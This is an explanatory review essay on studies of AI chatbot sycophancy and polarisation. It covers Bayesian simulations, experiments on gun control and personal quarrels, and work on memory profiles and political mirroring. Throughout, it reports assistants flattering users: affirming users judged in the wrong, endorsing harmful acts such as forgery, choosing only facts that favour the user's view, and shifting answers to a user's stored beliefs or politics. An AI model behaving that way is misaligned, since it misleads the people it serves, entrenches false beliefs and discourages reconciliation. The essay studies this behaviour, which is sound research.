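Chandra and colleagues gave each fact a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one. The user starts at even odds and believes the chatbot is impartial. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level, and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer.

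Certainty of this kind takes surprisingly little. A fact that points to an answer is 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5 times as likely if that answer is true, so each one multiplies the odds by 1.5. A fact on the other side cancels it out. What counts is therefore the surplus of confirming facts over opposing ones:

| Surplus of confirming facts | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
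| 4 | 5 to 1 | 83.5% |
| 8 | 26 to 1 | 96.2% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

Each fact is weak evidence, and someone who heard only one would be right to stay unsure. But twelve more facts for one side than the other are enough to raise confidence above 99 percent, and a conversation of 100 rounds is easily long enough to produce that surplus.

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users almost never became certain of the false answer when the chatbot was impartial. They did so more often as the chatbot became more sycophantic, and the increase was detectable even when only 10 percent of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was, half the users became certain of the false answer and half of the true one, depending on which they happened to voice first. A simulated chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled people, but less often than the sycophantic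 one at every level. Agreeing with users therefore does harm beyond that of making things up.

#### Allowing only true statements

In the simulations, stopping the chatbot from inventing facts helped, but a chatbot that reported only true facts could still flatter users by choosing which ones to report.

The model's settings show why. Suppose the user voices the false answer and the chatbot always flatters her. Only 40 percent of facts support that answer, but the chatbot chooses between two facts each round and needs only one that supports it. The chance of having at least one is 1 − (3/5)² = 64 percent, so in every 100 rounds she hears, on average, 64 supporting facts and 36 opposing ones, all of them true. If she kept voicing the same answer, she would reach a surplus of 12 supporting facts after about 43 rounds, compared with 12 if the chatbot could invent facts.

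The safeguard helps somewhat because the user gains confidence in the truth faster than she would in the falsehood. When she voices the true answer, the chatbot has an 84 percent chance of having a supporting fact to offer. But an unlucky start can lead her to favour the falsehood, and the chatbot then helps to sustain that belief.

#### Warning the user

The researchers then simulated a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often it is. She watches how closely its replies follow her opinions and revises her estimate of its honesty along with her view of vaccines.

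Warned users became falsely certain much less often. If the chatbot flattered them nearly all the time, they soon noticed, stopped trusting it and stayed near 50 percent confidence. If it flattered them only sometimes, they correctly concluded that its replies contained some real information and kept learning from them, but they couldn't tell which replies were flattery. When between 10 and 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, false certainty remained more common than with an impartial chatbot. It became less common again from 60 percent.

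Combining the safeguards did not solve the problem either. A warned user was more vulnerable to a chatbot that reported only true facts than to one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect. In the example above, the truthful chatbot had nothing flattering to report in 36 percent of rounds and had to contradict the user, which would make it look impartial.

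In a similar result from economics, a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to look for can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing, because the evidence is still informative and the judge has good reason to use it.

#### How much the simulations can tell us

The simulated user learns about vaccines only from one chatbot. Most people also have friends, newspapers and search engines, and even a few independent facts from these sources could stop a surplus from building up. The danger is therefore greatest for people who discuss a subject only with a chatbot.

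Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as the best case and infer that real people should be at least as vulnerable. That isn't obvious, because someone who pays little attention to what a chatbot tells her is less rational than the simulated user but also less vulnerable to this effect. Chandra and colleagues also take from Fanous and colleagues an estimate that real assistants are sycophantic 50 to 70 percent of the time. Most of the behaviour counted in that estimate was correcting wrong answers after an objection, so it is a poor guide to how often assistants pick facts to please users.

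Still, even a small risk could affect many people. Chandra and colleagues quote Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". They also note that two men described in the *New York Times* came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but still held on to their delusions.

### Flattery and political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on real political opinions, with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the four groups. One discussed gun control with the ordinary model, one with a version instructed to validate their views, and one with a version instructed to question them. The fourth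 talked about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after the conversation.

The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

Iyer reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, and that the disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the conversation about pets. Rathje and colleagues report that the disagreeable chatbot also lowered certainty. These changes are small, but they came from one brief conversation about issues on which most Americans had presumably already heard plenty of arguments.

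The ordinary model did not significantly increase extremity, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. This is the most important result for anyone worried about the assistants people actually use. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but it was large enough to detect the effect of deliberate flattery, so any effect of the ordinary model was probably smaller.

#### Facts or praise

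A flattering chatbot both praises the user's opinion and supplies facts that support it. In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated these by instructing some chatbots to provide facts and others to validate or disagree without giving any. When the chatbots gave facts, people became more extreme with the sycophantic one than with the disagreeable one. Without facts, there was no detectable difference in extremity between the two. Praise did affect how much people enjoyed the conversation.

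The result fits Burnstein and Vinokur's view that new arguments make people more extreme. It also fits Chandra and colleagues' simulations, in which a chatbot could mislead people by selecting facts without inventing any.

Making an assistant's tone less gushing would therefore do little to stop beliefs from hardening if the assistant still supplied only facts that support the user's view. A sober, well-sourced answer that leaves out the other side may harden a belief more than a reply full of compliments.

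#### Which chatbots seemed biased

People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, even though researchers had instructed both to take a side. They also preferred and chose to talk to the sycophantic ones. The people who most need to hear objections may therefore be the most likely to dismiss an assistant that raises them.

These participants seem to have judged the disagreeable chatbot's fairness partly by whether it agreed with them. Unlike members of Nguyen's echo chambers, they had no community that taught them to distrust it, but their beliefs end up insulated in much the same way.

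The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. A user who comes away thinking more highly of her own judgement might give less weight to the next person who disagrees with her, but testing that would take a separate experiment.

### Flattery in personal quarrels

Some of the strongest evidence on sycophancy concerns quarrels with friends and relatives, which an assistant is poorly placed to judge because it has only one side's account. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported experiments with 1,604 people, and the expanded version in *Science* in 2026 covers 2,405.

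They began by testing 11 language models without any instructions to flatter. The Decoder lists the three sets of material:

- 3,027 general requests for advice
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases in which other users had decided that they did
- 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature

The models sided with the Reddit posters in 51 percent of cases and endorsed the harmful actions in 47 percent. One person asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's answer praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

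#### What "49 percent more" means

The most widely quoted result is that the models affirmed users 49 percent more often than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives this figure, but Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports that models were twice as likely as people to affirm users, so they can't both be right.

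The 49 appears to be a difference in percentage points. On the general requests for advice, people affirmed the user 39 percent of the time. A rate 49 percent higher would be 58 percent. But The Decoder reports that even the least sycophantic model was 38 percentage points above the human rate, which puts it at 77 percent. On average, the models were 48 points above the human rate, at about 87 percent, which is a little more than twice as high.

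Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* explains that the 49 percent figure combines the requests for advice with the Reddit posts. The human rate for the Reddit posts is effectively zero, because the researchers picked only cases where people had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models' rate of 51 percent is therefore 51 points higher, and averaging that with the 48-point gap for the advice requests gives roughly 49. The models' flattery was considerably worse than the usual wording suggests, at least by the standards of the people who gave the human answers.

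#### Effects on the people who asked

In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. In a third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. People who got sycophantic replies were more convinced that they were in the right than those who got non-sycophantic ones, by 43 to 62 percent in the imagined conflicts and 25 percent in the real ones. They were also 10 to 28 percent less willing to apologise or help resolve the conflict.

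Participants also wrote open letters to the other person. In these letters, 75 percent of those who had talked to the non-sycophantic chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had talked to the sycophantic one. One likely reason is that the sycophantic replies hardly mentioned the other person's point of view. As with gun control, this omission may have mattered more than the chatbot's compliments.

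Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use that chatbot again. According to Stanford, participants considered both kinds of chatbot equally objective. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings would strengthen the behaviour that makes people less willing to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the reply's tone and where people thought it came from. A neutral, machine-like tone was no less harmful than a warm one, and people who knew that the reply came from an AI were just as susceptible. Knowing that a reply comes from an AI is a weaker warning than the one Chandra and colleagues simulated, which was knowing that the AI tends to flatter.

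The comparison group makes the size of these effects uncertain. In one example, a user had not invited a sibling to a family event. The sycophantic chatbot approved of the decision, while the non-sycophantic one called it unjustified and urged the user to consider the sibling's side. A gap of 25 percentage points in apologies could mean that flattery discouraged people from apologising, that criticism encouraged them to, or both. The Decoder notes that the experiments had no truly neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

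If both people in a quarrel consult a flattering assistant, each may become more certain that the other should apologise. That resembles affective polarisation between two people, but participants were reporting on their own conflicts, and flattery may not have the same effect on how much people like a political party.

### Ordinary assistants and opposed users

The unmodified models in these experiments behaved inconsistently. They approved of users' conduct far more readily than people did, and in the number puzzle GPT-5.1 raised confidence about as much as a version instructed to confirm. Yet on gun control, GPT-4o did not detectably make people more extreme, even though OpenAI had withdrawn an update to this model for flattery.

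The difference may depend on whether the assistant has an opposing case to present. Gun control has two well-known sides, and an ordinary assistant will probably mention arguments for both even while being pleasant. In a family quarrel it has only the user's version, and the number puzzle had no opposing camp. If so, ordinary assistants are more likely to harden private grievances and home-made theories than opinions on familiar political controversies. This would also fit Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which an ordinary assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

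Most of the participants' gains in certainty would not count as polarisation on any usual measure. Someone who puts her support for gun control at 7 out of 10 can become surer that 7 is right without moving to 8. Rathje and colleagues measured extremity separately and found that flattery increased it too. If flattery pushes supporters and opponents the same distance further from the midpoint, the gap between them grows by twice that distance, even without any discussion.

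Group polarisation would require these people to talk to each other afterwards. Friedkin argues that groups shift towards their most influential members, which suggests how assistants could contribute. People who have just become surer of a view may argue for it more forcefully, and if those with the most extreme views gain the most confidence from their assistants, they could pull like-minded groups further towards the extreme. In the experiments so far, participants talked only to the chatbot, but researchers could test for this group effect by giving some people a flattering assistant before a discussion like the one in Colorado.

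## The case that assistants bring opposed users closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together fits a broader argument about AI assistants. Two neighbours who open the same social media app see different posts. If both ask ChatGPT whether a vaccine is safe, the answers they get draw on the same training text, even if ChatGPT is politer about one neighbour's suspicions than a doctor would be. Hundreds of millions of people consult a handful of models trained on much the same record of human writing. Supporters of this argument accept that assistants flatter users, but they think a flattering answer usually still contains facts and objections the user lacked, and that these matter more than the flattery.

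The writer Dylan Matthews calls language models an "epistemically converging" technology, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. The philosopher Dan Williams built on this idea in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his claim that social media took influence away from experts and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion".

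The claim that chatbots steer people away from extreme positions goes back to a March 2026 analysis by John Burn-Murdoch in the *Financial Times*. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* reports that he used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political opinions. According to UnHerd (2026), he classed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as centre-left and Grok as centre-right, and expected chatbots to "nudge people away from the most extreme positions". UnHerd calls the analysis "at best, questionable".

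A survey of public opinion can show that a chatbot's answers are more moderate than the views of committed partisans. That makes convergence plausible, but only an experiment can show that using the chatbot changes people's opinions. If most chatbots are centre-left, convergence on their views would require conservatives to move further than liberals.

### Thirty decisions with and without an assistant

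In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, each participant made ten of the thirty decisions, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger. They made three or four after chatting with the ordinary assistant, three or four after chatting with the more sycophantic one, and the rest without a chat. The chats lasted about three minutes. Participants could edit the opening message, but by default it told the assistant which way they were leaning, so the assistant had a view to agree with.

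The researchers gave the ordinary assistant instructions meant to imitate ChatGPT. They gave the more sycophantic assistant the same instructions and also told it to help people feel confident in their leaning. To measure sycophancy, they listed the arguments for each side of every decision and had a language model record which ones came up. The ordinary assistant gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's side than against it, or about five for every three. With the more sycophantic assistant, 77 percent of the arguments supported the user's side.

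The ordinary assistant nevertheless narrowed the gap between opposed users' choices by 0.22 SD compared with no chat, and both sides moved by about the same amount. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 decisions. The only decision with even weak statistical evidence of divergence was how much to pay for two bags of coffee.

Part of this convergence may be an artefact. Three of the decisions were yes-or-no choices, and someone who already leans towards yes can only move towards no, so any chat that makes a few people waver will look like convergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those three choices with people's certainty about the right answer, the effect fell to 0.13 SD, which is well below the headline figure but still clearly different from zero.

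The more sycophantic assistant removed the convergence without causing divergence. Compared with no chat, it changed the gap by −0.03 SD, and the data are compatible with a widening of at most about 0.04 SD. However, it made people's confidence diverge by 0.12 SD. They became surer that the right answer lay on the side they had started on, even though their choices stayed where they would have been without a chat. This matters because people who are surer may be harder to persuade later.

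Few experts predicted this result. Most (82.3 percent) predicted divergence, and only 2.4 percent predicted both that the ordinary assistant would bring people together and that flattery would have the opposite effect. However, they answered questions about sycophancy before making their predictions, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that this may have led the experts to overrate its importance.

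People most likely converged because they learned something. Seven of the thirty decisions had a correct answer, and on those the ordinary assistant reduced people's errors by 0.12 SD. People also converged more when the assistant stated more facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments. These are only correlations, but longer chats did not produce more convergence, and the researchers found no sign that compliments made criticism easier to accept.

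### Whether the market will supply more flattery

The experiment used only two chatbots, and other assistants might flatter users much more. To check, Conlon and Schwardmann sent their sixty standard opening messages, one for each leaning on each decision, to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But 73.5 percent were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the deliberately flattering one. There has been no significant trend towards more flattery since 2024.

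Users did not seem to want more sycophancy either. On a five-point scale, participants rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance. These effects are tiny, but they are the opposite of what a company would want if it hoped to attract users with extra flattery.

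This seems to contradict the findings of Cheng and Rathje and their colleagues, whose participants preferred the flattering chatbots. But those participants were comparing flattery with criticism or disagreement, while Conlon and Schwardmann's were comparing a lot of flattery with a moderate amount. Both results make sense if people like some flattery and companies already supply about as much as people want. Companies would then have little commercial reason to increase flattery, which is reassuring, but also little reason to reduce it.

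The comparison of models covers only their first replies, so it would miss an assistant that starts out balanced and becomes more agreeable as the conversation goes on.

### A model of users who expect flattery

It is still puzzling that a slanted assistant can bring opposed users closer together. Someone who hears five arguments for her side and three against would become more extreme if she just counted them.

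Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and correct for it. In their model, the assistant has a best estimate *s* of the right answer and shifts its advice towards the user's leaning by an amount β, the flattery. The user subtracts the flattery she expects, β̄, and averages the result with her own opinion, giving the advice a weight *w*. If the two users' opinions start Δμ apart, the advice changes the gap between them by

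w × [2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

The flattery counts twice because it pushes the two users in opposite directions. If they expect exactly as much flattery as they get, the flattery term disappears and the gap shrinks by *w* × Δμ, however large the flattery is.

Suppose two friends are each deciding how much of a $100 bonus to invest in shares. One is inclined to invest $70 and the other $30, so they start $40 apart. The assistant's best estimate is $50, and each friend gives its advice the same weight as her own opinion.

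| Flattery in the advice | Flattery they expect | Advice they get | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $60 and $40 | $60 and $40 | $20 |
| $10 | None | $60 and $40 | $65 and $35 | $30 |
| $30 | $10 | $80 and $20 | $70 and $30 | $40 |
| $40 | $10 | $90 and $10 | $75 and $25 | $50 |

In the top row, each friend subtracts $10 of flattery, recovers the honest estimate of $50, and moves halfway towards it. Friends who expect no flattery still converge if there is only a little, because the advice they get differs less than their opinions did. Unexpected flattery of $30 exactly cancels the information, so nobody moves, much as in the experiment with the more sycophantic assistant, and any more than $30 moves the friends apart.

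The model predicts that people who are used to assistants will converge more, because they expect flattery and correct for it. In the experiment, people who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 SD and the others by 0.10 SD. But the regular users also found the chats much more useful, so perhaps they gave the advice more weight, which would increase convergence even if nobody corrected for flattery.

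#### Why other simulated users stay vulnerable

Chandra and colleagues also simulated rational users who knew about flattery and found that some still became almost certain of something false. The two models differ in several assumptions.

One difference between the models is how flattery affects the information a user gets. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, it adds a fixed amount to an honest estimate, so a user who knows the amount can subtract it and recover the estimate. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, flattery replaces a fact the user would otherwise have heard, and she can't recover that fact.

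The models also differ in what users know beforehand. Conlon and Schwardmann assume that experienced users are right about the average amount of flattery. In Chandra and colleagues' model, warned users start by treating every rate of flattery from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and have to work out the actual rate from the same replies they use to learn about the world.

Finally, Conlon and Schwardmann's user gets one piece of advice, while Chandra and colleagues' user talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. The chatbot responds to her latest opinion each time, so an unlucky start can reinforce itself.

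Both models could be right, because they measure different things. Conlon and Schwardmann measure how the average gap changes, while Chandra and colleagues measure how often someone ends up at least 99 percent sure of a falsehood. When flattery was moderate in Chandra and colleagues' model, warned users learned the truth on average, but a few became almost certain of something false. Assistants could therefore bring most people closer together while leading a small number into a firmly held false belief, and an experiment with three-minute chats would probably detect only the convergence.

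### Political opinions

One objection is that investing a bonus is not like taking sides on abortion. People don't usually choose friends or vote based on how they split a budget between milk and juice. Only one of the thirty decisions concerned government policy. Participants had to decide whether to support a plan that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 percent inflation, and no party has campaigned for that plan. For the moral decisions as a group, the estimated convergence was only 0.07 SD, which is too small to distinguish from zero, but the estimate is also too uncertain to show that moral decisions differ from the others. Conlon and Schwardmann say that flattery may be more harmful where people's identities are at stake.

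Hewitt and colleagues tested ordinary assistants on public policy in an experiment called DeliberationBench. They had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. A quarter of the participants talked about travel, and the rest discussed policy proposals. Roughly half of the 65 proposals were about American politics, such as taxes, voting and energy, and the others were about how chatbots should behave. The researchers chose proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered so they could test whether a chat changes opinions in the way that discussion with other citizens does.

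Support for proposals tended to move in the same direction in the chats as it had in the deliberative polls. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues argue that this is a good sign, because people with different politics can accept informed discussion as a fair way to change someone's mind.

But people did not end up closer together. The spread of opinions, measured as a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.11 points on the American political questions and by 0.10 on the questions about chatbots. In the deliberative polls it had fallen by 0.13. The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed after the chats (+0.03 points), whereas it had narrowed in the deliberative polls.

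The rise in spread was statistically significant when Hewitt and colleagues compared opinions before and after the chats, but not when they compared the change with that among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07). The rise is therefore weaker evidence than the before-and-after result suggests, because some of it may have come from answering the same questions twice.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the lack of convergence, and the flat partisan gap doesn't rule this out. If the standard deviation of answers is 3 and the parties start 2 points apart, pushing everyone outwards enough to raise the standard deviation by 0.1 would widen the partisan gap by only about 0.07, which is hard to distinguish from no change.

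The opening message may also have contributed. By default, participants asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner and help them explore their own views. An assistant that takes this request literally will follow the user's lead, and may raise fewer objections than one asked which side has the better case.

### Conspiracy beliefs

The best-known evidence that chatbots can move people away from extreme positions is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue against it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. People who chatted about something unrelated hardly changed their minds.

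This surprised many researchers, who had thought conspiracy theories were almost immune to evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that the effect persisted in later experiments when the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to persuade them, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message written for that person. Only forbidding the AI to use facts and arguments substantially reduced the effect, which suggests that these mattered much more than rapport or storytelling.

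The same researchers also found that belief fell when they told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them. This is closer to ordinary use, because few people would choose an assistant meant to change their mind. Still, the AI gave evidence against the belief, and an ordinary assistant might soften that evidence for a user who clearly wanted to hear that she was right.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that conversations with a language model also reduced belief in theories that spring up straight after a crisis, when there is less established evidence to cite. However, people who had discussed theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk were no less prone to conspiracy theories about a later mass shooting. Their belief in other popular theories may have fallen by 2 or 3 points, but that result depends on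 how the researchers adjust for people who didn't return for the follow-up.

These conversations narrow disagreement by moving believers towards the majority, but the direction depends on the chatbot's instructions. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people named a theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned to a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots that argued for the theory were persuasive too. So the persuasiveness of these conversations isn't enough to show that assistants bring people together. For that to happen, assistants also need to give people on both sides roughly the same account of the facts when nobody has told them which side to take.

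### Agreement on one model's view

Assistants may bring people together, but critics worry that if everyone consults similar models, opinions may become more uniform without becoming more accurate. Hvylya reports that Williams sees chatbots as a version of the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed over a century ago to gather facts and explain them to the public. If everyone relied on one such bureau, they would all be exposed to its mistakes.

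Shared errors are the clearest danger. If five newspapers each get one story in ten wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, a reader who goes with the majority will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If all five copy the same news agency, she will be wrong 10 percent of the time, and their agreement will make her surer of the mistake. Someone who checks ChatGPT's answer with Gemini may likewise become surer of a mistake that both make.

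Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest that this worry is realistic. They tested six models from six companies, and users' ratings of them varied a good deal, with GPT-5 scoring lower than the others on most qualities. Yet the models changed people's opinions in very similar ways, and the researchers could not distinguish any overall difference from chance. Choosing a different assistant may therefore make little difference to how someone's opinions are influenced. But the spread of views did not shrink in the experiment, so a common influence need not make opinions uniform.

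People may also absorb opinions from a model without asking for them. In an experiment published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, AI writing suggestions nudged people's views on social issues even when they ignored the suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, says few people realise this is happening. Users can argue with a chatbot when they disagree with it, but this is harder if they haven't noticed its influence.

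*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) traces the uniformity of assistants' answers partly to training. Companies combine many people's ratings into one measure of a good answer. If 60 percent of raters like blunt answers and 40 percent like careful ones, the model learns to be blunt with everyone. The raters are also disproportionately English-speaking, Western and educated, so minority views are both underrepresented and outvoted. The paper makes an argument about how models learn but offers no new evidence about effects on users' opinions.

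Gârbacea's remedy is to train models on each user's own preferences, though she acknowledges that this could create filter bubbles. An assistant that gives everyone the same answer risks spreading the same mistakes, but tailoring answers to each person removes much of its power to bring people together. A company could avoid some of this conflict by personalising how an assistant explains something while keeping the facts and the opposing arguments the same for everyone.

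How bad convergence is also depends on the question. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people became more accurate on the seven decisions with a correct answer, so they were not just adopting a shared error. How much to give a stranger has no correct answer, so convergence there can't be checked in the same way. If an assistant gradually led everyone to the same level of generosity, polarisation would fall, but it isn't obvious that anyone would be better off.

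### How far the experiments conflict

Some of these experiments suggest that chatbots push people apart or harden their beliefs, while others suggest that chatbots moderate those beliefs. Much of this conflict disappears when the experiments' comparison groups are set side by side. The table adds two experiments summarised by the Social Science Research Council, in which 1,035 American adults chatted about either polarised topics, such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine, or something non-political.

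| Experiment | Chatbot | Comparison | Topic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No chat | Thirty decisions | Choices converged |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic | No chat | Thirty decisions | No change in the gap between choices; confidence diverged |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Ordinary | Chat about travel | 65 policy proposals | Partisan gap unchanged; spread possibly up |
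| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary | Chat about pets | Gun control | No detectable rise in extremity |
| Rathje and colleagues | Sycophantic | Chat about pets | Gun control | More extreme and more certain |
| Batista and Griffiths | Ordinary | Random examples | Number puzzle | Fewer right answers, more confidence |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic | Non-sycophantic chatbot | Personal quarrels | Surer of being right, less willing to apologise |
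| Costello and colleagues | Arguing against the user | Unrelated chat | Conspiracy theories | Belief fell |
| Social Science Research Council | Arguing against the user | Non-political chat | Polarised political topics | Less extreme |

Three of these experiments compared chatting with an ordinary assistant to having no chat or a chat on an unrelated topic. One found opposed users moving closer together, and the other two found no clear change. The strongest evidence of harm comes from chatbots that researchers told to flatter users, or from comparisons with something more honest or more critical than an ordinary assistant.

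In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the more sycophantic assistant left opposed users 0.18 SD further apart than the ordinary one did, but no further apart than if they had decided alone. Whether sycophancy appears to increase polarisation therefore depends on whether the baseline is an ordinary assistant or no assistant, and this accounts for most of the apparent conflict with Cheng and colleagues and with Batista and Griffiths.

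It doesn't explain why ordinary assistants brought people together on the thirty decisions but not on political questions, since the comparison groups there were similar. Perhaps people had already heard the main arguments about gun control, whereas few had ever thought about how to split a budget between two goods. Vinokur and Burnstein's students likewise converged less on popular topics. The conspiracy experiments also fit this account, because the chatbot could give believers specific facts they hadn't seen, and even strongly held beliefs weakened.

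Hewitt and colleagues' results fit it less well. Many of their proposals were obscure, such as greater investment in hydrogen fuel or rules about which sources a chatbot should cite, yet the spread of opinions still didn't fall. Perhaps people argue differently about policy than about their own money, or perhaps a chatbot raises fewer objections when people ask it to help explore their views than when they ask it for advice. Researchers could test the second explanation by giving people the same political question and the same assistant, and varying only whether they ask it to explore their opinion or to tell them what they might be getting wrong.

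## Whether long-term personalised use differs from a single conversation

Participants in most experiments on assistants had one short chat with a system that had no information about them beyond what they typed. In everyday use, the software may store details about its users and draw on them in later answers. Users choose their own questions, often in response to earlier answers, and can switch from an assistant they dislike to another. Companies also train new models partly on what people wrote to the old ones. Any of these could make a small effect grow over months, or undo the convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found after three minutes.

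### Memory and profiles

A memory feature typically condenses past conversations into short notes about the user and adds them to the text the model processes before it answers. To test whether such background makes models more agreeable, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students ask a chatbot whatever they normally would for two weeks. They then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, each by a writer whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The models answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short profile drawn from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user was at fault.

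| Model | Sycophantic replies, no background | Change with full history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, the profile raised agreement far more than the history it came from, although it contained less information. Jain and colleagues suspect this was because the instructions that came with the profile told the model to personalise its answer. Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated text of the same length raised agreement by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini.

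GPT-5.2, the successor to the newest of these models, GPT-5.1, was also susceptible. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user voiced a scientific misconception or a dubious moral principle. They then asked the model a question to which that belief suggested the wrong answer, and counted how often it gave up an answer it had got right without any background. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7 percent of the time when given the full conversation, but 18 to 41 percent of the time when given notes from three commercial memory systems. On science questions, the rate stayed below 4 percent.

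The notes seem to do harm partly because of what they leave out. If a user argues that lying on a CV is fine because everyone does it, and the assistant objects, the memory system may store the user's opinion without the objection. With one system, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7 percent) or criticised them (42.1 percent), but it dropped to 6.9 percent if the user had conceded the point. Correct stored beliefs also fixed many of the model's mistakes, so memory pulls answers towards the user's view whether or not that view is right.

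In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models stored beliefs about a user and found a median failure rate of 97 percent on their sycophancy questions. But they had searched for combinations of memories and questions that reliably made models fail, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

#### Political answers

Jain and colleagues also had two models explain government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, and asked the students how well each explanation matched their views. Conversation history made no difference on average. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations matched that student's views better, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

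Whether assistants mirror a user's politics depends heavily on the company and the topic. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), in which a simulated user revealed a randomly assigned political identity and then pressed the assistant for an opinion. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with users of every leaning, Google's Gemma refused to take sides, and xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. Claude gave strong conservatives an answer 35 percent of the time, though it did not adopt their view, and it almost never gave other users an answer. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems each kept the same position regardless of the user's political identity.

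The argument that assistants bring people together depends on users with opposing views getting much the same answer. Based on these results, that assumption is reasonable for climate change but poor for abortion, at least for GPT users.

Timoneda's simulated users revealed their politics within the same chat, whereas *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions. It found that the answers suited the persona's politics, but it used only one Republican and one Democratic persona, too few to estimate the size of the effect.

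### One-sided questions

An assistant with no memory can still give two people different information if they ask different questions. Leung and Urminsky (2025), whose work Batista and Griffiths summarise, found that people often use search terms that reflect what they already suspect, such as "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects". People don't notice that these terms are one-sided or correct for the one-sided results.

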